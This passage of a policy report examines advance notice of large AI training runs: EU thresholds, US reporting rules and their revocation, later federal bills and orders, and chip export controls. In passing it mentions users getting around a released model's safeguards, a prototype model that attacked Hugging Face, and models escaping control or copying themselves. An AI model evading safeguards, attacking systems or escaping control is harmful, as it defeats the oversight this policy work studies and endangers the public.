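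The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

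A team of that size can easily read a few compute estimates a month, but judging a developer's claim that its model poses no systemic risk takes more work. If the Commission asked for fuller notices that included testing and security plans, it would need more specialists to use them.

### The review of the threshold

The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold. Article 51 lets it change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without a full revision of the AI Act. It can also add other measures, such as test results, to keep the definition in line with technical progress. Until the threshold changes, developers must still notify at 10^25.

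Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended, would cover far fewer models. It would also make it harder to identify when a provider knows its model will cross the threshold, because more frontier runs would end close to it.

The difficulty arises partly because a single threshold triggers both the notice and the presumption that the heavier obligations apply. Those obligations account for most of the burden that France and Germany want to reduce, since the notice itself takes a developer very little work. With two thresholds, the EU could keep the duty to notify at 10^25 and presume systemic risk only from 10^26. The Commission would still learn of the smaller runs, and their developers would no longer have to argue for exemption from obligations meant for the most advanced models. This would probably require an amendment to the Act, because Article 52 ties the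 notice to the same condition that classifies a model as posing systemic risk.

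## How the United States moved from reports on training to reviews before release

The United States required developers to report on training before the European Union did, and American officials could ask for far more than a compute estimate. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months. Most later federal and state measures deal with models that developers have already trained.

### What the 2023 order required

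President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

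Companies had to report any current or planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attacks. They also had to report who held each model's weights, how they guarded the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on testing, companies had to share results only from tests they had already chosen to run, on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

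The order set temporary thresholds, which the Commerce Department could later change. The main threshold was 10^26 FLOP, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster of 100 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed would reach the lower threshold in about a month, so it could have applied to universities and small biotechnology companies. The lower threshold partly addresses the objection that a specialised model can be dangerous at a small fraction of the usual scale.

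Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whatever it was used for. The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

The temporary threshold was badly worded for advance notification. It applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests a finished model, although the same section required reports on planned training. The department's later proposal avoided this by making the training run the trigger.

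### The legal basis

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents influence industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Congress has widened the law's definition of national defence over the years to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

According to LawAI, the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one on AI in 1994. Requiring AI companies to report indefinitely was new. Republican officials and libertarian groups argued that Biden was using an emergency power in peacetime to control private companies.

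*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) called this a reasonable policy complaint but a weak legal argument, because section 705 is broadly written and presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production. LawAI, which published the article, had reached the same view in a memorandum. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

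The more practical weakness was that a new president could revoke the order in a day. The Act was also temporary. Congress had last renewed it in 2019, until September 2025, so even a final rule would have depended on another renewal.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) described the aim as access to key information about some of AI companies' most sensitive projects. The answers are confidential under the Act, so outsiders don't know which companies replied or what training they had planned.

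A single survey goes out of date quickly, and in September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system. The Federal Register published the proposal as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

Anyone in the United States, or any American company or university, would have had to email the bureau if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. Notices would have been due each year on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A company that had reported once would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row.

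The bureau would have replied to each notice with questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. The questions would have covered the same subjects as the 2023 order, but the bureau could have added others. Companies that refused would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to Bullock.

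The bureau also changed the rule on clusters, raising the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Without that condition, an owner could not have avoided reporting by splitting a well-connected cluster between two buildings. The minimum computing speed stayed at 10^20 operations a second. A separate survey would have covered biological models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations.

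The proposal counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training but did not specify whether a developer should add their operations to those used in pre-training. A company that used 9×10^25 operations in pre-training and 2×10^25 in reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold.

Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person. Split among five, it is about half a year's work for one person. The estimate could have been too low if the bureau had asked many extra questions, but that much staff time would cost very little compared with a frontier training run.

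The bureau would have received notice of runs and had unusually broad powers to ask questions, but no power to delay or forbid a run. The official justification was narrower than the argument for advance notification. To stay within the Defense Production Act, the bureau said it needed to know whether American industry could supply the armed forces with reliable and secure models, and whether enemies might misuse them.

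### How much warning the rule would have given

Because each quarterly notice would have covered the next six months, officials would have learned of any run planned at least six months ahead between three and six months before training began. If a developer had planned in early January to start a run on 1 June, its notice of 15 January would have covered plans until 15 July. Officials would have heard about the run four and a half months before it started, leaving ample time to ask questions and read the answers.

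A run planned at short notice could have escaped advance notification. If the developer with 50,000 chips had decided on 16 April to start on 1 May, it would have reached 10^26 FLOP after about 58 days, near the end of June, before its next notice was due on 15 July. Such runs would probably have been rare, because developers usually know the approximate size of a large run at least three months ahead. A rule requiring an extra notice whenever plans changed would have covered such runs.

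Companies and trade groups asked for less frequent reports. Anthropic suggested two a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) suggested one. If each report still covered the following six months, two a year would have included every run planned far enough ahead, but some runs might have been reported only days before they started. With one report a year, a developer could have started a run without advance notice during the six months the report didn't cover.

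The American proposal was stronger than the European duty in some ways. Officials would have learned about the security of a training run as well as its size, and about models the company never meant to sell, since the run itself would have triggered the notice. If OpenAI had made the prototype that attacked Hugging Face with a new run of more than 10^26 operations, the American rule would have required a notice, while European law might not have. But the European threshold is ten times lower and covers many more of the models that companies sell.

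### The end of the requirement

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (U.S. Code, notes). Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which described earlier AI policies as barriers to American innovation. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order did not mention reports on training.

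The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, when AGORA, a database of AI policies, last recorded its text in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a final version or a formal withdrawal. In October 2024, Bullock predicted that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration chose to scrap them.

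xAI released Grok-3, probably the first model above 10^26 FLOP, a month after the revocation. Its training probably began while the order was still in force. The survey may have told officials about it in advance, but the government has published nothing that would show whether it did.

Revoking the order did not repeal section 705. As long as the Defense Production Act remains in force, an administration could send out another survey about planned training without a new law. Belfield's proposed path to stricter regulation began with notice of planned runs and was meant to build on existing requirements. The United States would now have to reintroduce the notice requirement to follow that path.

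### State laws on frontier developers

Several states have passed laws on frontier AI since the revocation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Illinois has a closely related law, SB 315. All three use training compute to define which developers they cover, but their main requirements are published safety frameworks, documents that accompany a release, and incident reports.

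California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from their models. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares American and Chinese emergency rules. New York's law has almost the same text but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, compared with $1 million in California.

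Journalists, researchers and competitors can read a published framework and point out when a company breaks its own promises, whereas only officials can read a confidential notice. A framework can also affect what happens during training, for example by committing the company to protect the weights of an unfinished model. But it applies to all of a company's models and may stay the same for a year, so a state official could read every published framework without learning that a company planned to start its largest run next month.

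The federal government has tried to discourage state regulation of AI, though Congress declined in July 2025 to ban state AI laws for ten years. In December, Trump ordered officials to set up a litigation task force and to make some federal funding depend on states' AI laws, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An executive order generally cannot override state laws, so removing them would take an act of Congress.

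### Voluntary access before release

By 2026, models that could find and exploit software flaws had made the Trump administration more interested in frontier AI. The president planned to sign a broad executive order on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly received calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concerns that the earlier version would make American companies less competitive.

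The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, set up the voluntary scheme for up to 30 days of early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The definition in the White House's text of the order does not use compute.

Unlike the 2023 threshold, these tests let officials designate a model based on whether it is unusually good at hacking, regardless of its size. Officials cannot test a model before its training begins, but a developer could submit an unfinished version during training.

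The order also directs agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Thirty days may be enough to repair some important programs before a model becomes widely available, but it leaves hospitals and local utilities little time to install the repairs. The order calls for officials to help them get defensive tools.

No company has to take part, and the order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licensing. However, TechTarget questioned how voluntary taking part would be for companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for government contracts.

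### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after signing the order, the government took much stronger action. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use, after giving officials a preview and working with them to reduce risks. On 12 June, after reports that users could get around the safeguards and create cybersecurity threats, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

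The department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Under export rules, showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it shut down access to the affected models worldwide.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users, and four days later it lifted the controls. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued the government over the loss of access. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

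HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The firm argues that the threat of sudden controls makes it risky for developers to stay out of the "voluntary" scheme. That describes the pressure fairly, but taking part did not protect Anthropic from such controls.

The controls limited who could use a finished model but did not stop Anthropic from training another. Earlier notice of training would probably not have revealed the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, because developers usually add and test safeguards late. But it might have given officials and Anthropic time to agree on how to restrict access if something went wrong, and to build tools such as a system for checking citizenship, which takes longer than 90 minutes.

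### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord does not require companies to notify the government of training runs. An auditor with broad access might learn about planned runs, but that would help officials prepare only if the auditor could tell them.

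### What the FRONTIER Act would require before training

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, dated July 2026, is much more detailed than the accord and would be legally binding. The bill requires registration and a report at release, but not notice of each training run. Several of its other duties apply during training and could give officials some information about a company's plans.

#### Registration and company size

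A large developer has 90 days to register after it first qualifies, which may happen when it starts training. The developer with 50,000 chips could therefore complete its first run above 10^26 FLOP before it had to give the government even its name and address. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or about $2 million for a seven-month run, which is small compared with the cost of training.

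A company counts as large only if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but sold nothing would not have to register, publish a framework or send summaries of risks from internal use. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish a document when it released a model.

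#### Independent assessors

Officials would be most likely to hear about planned training through independent assessors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to examine how they control catastrophic risks. The assessor could see unredacted records and interview staff, and would cover internal use as well as releases. It would report to the department at least every six months.

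A competent assessor would probably notice preparations for a very large run, but the bill doesn't tell assessors to report planned training, and a run could start soon after one report and finish before the next. The department might be able to fill this gap without another law. The developer must send its own report after each assessment, and the bill lets officials add to what that report must contain by regulation. They could try to require the dates and expected compute of runs planned for the next six months, though a developer might object that this information had nothing to do with the assessment.

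#### The power to suspend development

The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

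The secretary could first issue a provisional order, normally after hearing from the company and giving it a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency, the secretary could issue the order before doing either. The order would last up to 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The government would have to show that it had adequate evidence.

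A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times but would need to establish the danger again each time. A company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, so a developer could not avoid the order through distillation.

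Because "development" includes training, the secretary could probably halt a run that was under way. The bill is less clear about a run that has not started. An established developer is already covered because of its earlier models. But the secretary would have to show that developing a model that did not yet exist presented an imminent risk, and a forecast based on compute would rarely be enough to show that.

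The secretary would also need to know about the run. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it, and companies would have the same time to report a serious incident, but both routes depend on somebody recognising the danger. With advance notification, officials could decide which runs to watch and ask about them while a problem could still be corrected without suspending anything.

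The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of June 2026, when Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey and no hearing beforehand. The outcome would depend on whether the government based its action on catastrophic risk or on a lesser threat.

#### The effect on state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new disclosure duties on developers related to catastrophic risk, including duties to disclose information about a model's training. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would therefore probably be unable to require notice of large training runs, even though the bill itself does not require it. For supporters of advance notification, passing the bill unchanged could be worse than leaving states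 free to act.

Officials could also raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but not lower it. That would suit a law aimed at the largest models, but Congress would have to lower the threshold itself if smaller models became dangerous as training methods improved.

### Other federal proposals

Anthropic has circulated a rival bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require organisations that evaluate models to have a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's bill would give developers more protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but the process would be slower. It would also make early information more valuable, because government lawyers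 would need time to gather evidence.

Also in October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models. A compute figure doesn't include this information, but two runs of the same size may carry different risks if human researchers direct one and AI agents design most of the other. If companies disclosed this before training rather than at release, officials could ask who was checking the agents' work while the company could still change how it built the model.

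Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

### The case for acting at release

The Trump administration has mainly argued that regulation slows American companies down. This is a serious argument against making developers wait for permission, but a weak one against the 2024 proposal, which involved no waiting and would have taken companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. The June 2026 export controls disrupted Anthropic's business far more than the proposal's quarterly email would have.

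Reviews before release let officials test a real system and can cover dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A voluntary scheme also avoids the dispute over the Defense Production Act and can begin without a vote in Congress. On these points the change was an improvement, at least for models whose developers choose to take part.

Officials have lost time and coverage. Suppose the developer that starts training on 1 June finishes at the end of December and offers the model to trusted partners on 1 February.

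| Rule | When officials hear about the model | If the developer never releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule of 2024 | 15 January of the previous year, before training | The same date |
| Executive Order 14409 | Early January, if the developer gives the full 30 days' access | Never, unless the developer asks about it |
| FRONTIER Act | By 1 February, or earlier if an assessor or a summary of internal risks mentions it | Only through an assessor, a summary of internal risks or an incident report |

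The 2024 rule would have given officials more than a year's warning before a model's release, compared with about a month under the current scheme. The current scheme also doesn't guarantee any warning of a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, and a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to join.

The government could recover some of this time, while keeping release reviews, by asking developers that join the scheme under Executive Order 14409 to say when they expect to start their next large training run. The order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences, preclearance or permits, but an unconditional notice is none of these.

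## The AI chip supply chain as a point of control

The United States stopped requiring reports on training in January 2025, but it still decides which foreign buyers can get advanced AI chips. It can do this because the chips pass through several chokepoints, which are stages of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can limit everyone downstream. A government could also use these chokepoints to support a requirement that developers give advance notice of large training runs.

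### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so a competitor is unlikely to appear quickly. Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make other tools that chip factories need.

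The factories, known as fabs, use these machines to build each chip in layers. Taiwan's TSMC dominates this stage. In 2020, it had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) to other companies' designs, and South Korea's Samsung had the rest.

The processor needs a very fast supply of data, so an AI chip also contains stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A packaging plant then joins the memory and the processor into a single unit. TSMC does much of this packaging for the leading AI chips, and specialised firms do some.

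Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, including TSMC, to make them. It had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2023, excluding Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. TSMC also makes those chips, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC's fabs.

Most of the finished chips go to data centres that a few large cloud and AI companies own or rent. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023, many of which did little AI work.

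### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easy for governments to control. It is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Large AI clusters are detectable because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, owned by Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, shows how much outsiders can learn without the owner's help. Epoch AI's researchers counted and measured its cooling units in satellite images, then calculated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts.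 The researchers checked this against the site's substation and backup generators, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

Some sites would be harder to find. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, or spread a training run over many small sites.

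Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip also can't do two customers' work at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and in the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed. American export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000 at its 8-bit speed.

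Because the supply chain is concentrated, a government has few companies to regulate and few allies to persuade. Belfield compares this with the nuclear industry, where each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three.

### What chip control adds to a duty to notify

Control of chips can give officials sales records that show who holds enough of them for a notifiable run. A nine-month run, the longest that Epoch AI expects to be worthwhile, would need about 10,600 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Those chips would have cost about $360 million at their launch price. Officials who knew every holder of more than 10,000 H100s could ask those that had sent no notice how they were using them. About 1,100 chips would be enough to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP,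 so the list of holders would be much longer and less useful.

Sales records often don't show who uses a chip, because many users rent their chips. Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips, so the sales invoices would name its cloud providers. Officials would need to know about leases as well as sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China is using compute without a "know your customer" scheme, in which cloud companies check who is renting from them.

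Control of chips also gives a government leverage, because it can make supply depend on compliance. Belfield suggests that a company that refused oversight should not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Losing access to new chips is a serious threat because new generations arrive so quickly that a developer can't stay at the frontier with an old stock. But a cutoff takes time to have an effect. At the end of 2025, OpenAI already had enough chips to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about six days, so cutting off its supply would have hurt its plans for the next year without stopping a run that month.

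Export controls also apply only to foreign buyers, and most frontier developers are American. To use this leverage at home, the United States would need a separate law on domestic sales or leases.

The supply chain provides information about chips and leverage over who gets them, but neither shows what the chips are computing. A company with 20,000 H100s would have the same invoices whether it was using them to train a model that requires notification or to answer customers' questions. Sastry and colleagues say that identifying the models in a data centre would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use its computers, which raises privacy concerns. Cottier and Bye could infer from Huawei's documents that much of the equipment at Horinger was meant for large AI models, but not whether anyone was training one.

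### American export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first broad export controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and the equipment used to make the chips, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also apply to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, such as chips from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

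Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower connections, which put them just outside the limits. The October 2023 revision extended the controls to those chips. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* describes the aim as restricting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

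#### The diffusion framework

In January 2025, the departing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group. It also covered the weights of some AI models. Buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures would have had access to large clusters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This was the closest the United States has come to making the world's chip supply depend on how safely and securely buyers handle their AI.

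Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the meantime, companies were unsure which provisions still applied.

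A companion rule from the same month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), remains in force. It requires fabs and packaging companies to check whom they are working for. They must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the government has approved its designer or they can show otherwise. Because the supply chain is concentrated, checks at a few factories cover thousands of possible customers.

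#### Sales to China

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls on China. In August 2025, it ended an arrangement that let some foreign chipmakers send American equipment to their Chinese fabs without a licence. In January 2026, it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100, case by case. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

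The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued against such sales. It estimated that China's own chipmakers would need until 2028 or 2029 to match the computing power of three million H200s. Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling H200s under these licences.

#### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies that could not import chips could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the threshold.

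An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so 750 of them would reach this limit. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to carry out a training run that a notification law would normally cover.

Exporters must also find out whether Chinese companies own or control a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These checks could supply some of the information about renters that sales records lack, but exporters have no general duty to ask about the size of customers' training runs.

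The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Previously, shipments to about 40 countries needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Malaysia will require its data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

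#### Bills before Congress

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200. The Match Act would require officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then to impose American controls on foreign companies such as ASML.

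The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way of showing that chips sent abroad have not reached forbidden countries. The version that a House committee passed in March gave the commerce secretary up to a year to introduce this requirement, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

### The Secure Chips Agreement

None of these controls rewards a country for supervising AI development. Belfield proposes a treaty that would do so, called the Secure Chips Agreement. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. Under the agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries whose regulation of frontier AI met the standards of a new International AI Agency.

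Belfield would build up to this in four phases:

1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, and auditors inspect some of them at random. If a chip goes missing, the last holder on record is responsible.
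3. Members require security features in the chips themselves.
4. Members stop supplying countries that do not take part in the agency's system.

If a country wanted chips, its companies would probably have to give notice of large training runs, since notice is the first step in Belfield's scheme for domestic regulation. The agreement is meant to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract developers by leaving them unsupervised. A country that lost its certification could regain access to chips by correcting the problem.

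The agreement would need few founding members, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also leave nearly all chip trade unaffected. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield acknowledges three drawbacks. Buyers would have more reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that divides the world into those that may have large clusters and those that may not. And China might see the agreement as hostile, although it would offer China a way to regain access.

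American policy has since made chip supply depend on a country's behaviour, but for other reasons. In July 2026, BIS let the UAE government and certain companies there receive advanced chips without a licence. It cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its promises to invest in American data centres and its commitment to prevent diversion. It mentioned no rules for frontier AI developers. The United States would also find it awkward to demand notification laws abroad while it has none. Developers would have reason to doubt an agreement that depended on American policy, which has been changeable.

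### How long the chokepoint will hold

China has suppliers at every stage from lithography to data centres, but they are far behind. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investment commentary by Heffernan, collects figures on the early stages, including an estimate by the Center for a New American Security of how many of each fab's chips work. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the total computing power of the chips each company produces.

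| Stage | Main Chinese supplier | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | SMEE | Announced a 28-nanometre machine in 2023, but no fab has used it |
| Fabrication | SMIC | About 26% of its 7-nanometre chips work, against 90% at TSMC |
| Memory | CXMT | 9.5% of world revenue from DRAM, the general type of memory; only small-scale production of advanced HBM |
| AI chips | Huawei | About 4% of the computing power that Nvidia produces |
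| Data centres | Huawei, at Horinger | About 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest |

Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, and that growing Chinese production will narrow the gap to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

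Some Chinese and Western observers think such comparisons overlook what matters. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that China can make up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them with better networks and software. A Huawei executive went further in 2025 and claimed that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Linking more chips takes more electricity, since Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power, and China has enough electricity to do it. But better networks only help a company use the chips it has, and Huawei cannot make enough.

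Chinese developers are using more domestic chips. These chips now run some popular models for users and are beginning to train others, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Running models is weak evidence of independence from Western chips, because a small group of chips can run a copy of a model, whereas training needs tens of thousands to work together for weeks. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Whether this is technically plausible remains an open question, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when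 they can get them.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that China has access to computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chips designed by American companies will provide about 65% of the 2027 total. The estimate includes legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The rented chips account for 1 million H100-equivalents now and 2.8 million in 2027. If the November rule ended all such rentals, China would still have about 6 million in 2027.

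Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small. More recent allegations are large, and include the smuggling of $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro Computer with Nvidia chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*. Even allowing for the servers' other parts, that sum could probably buy tens of thousands of chips, enough for a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Penalties can also come years after the violation. Applied Materials illegally shipped chipmaking machines to China through South Korea in 2021 and 2022, and agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million.

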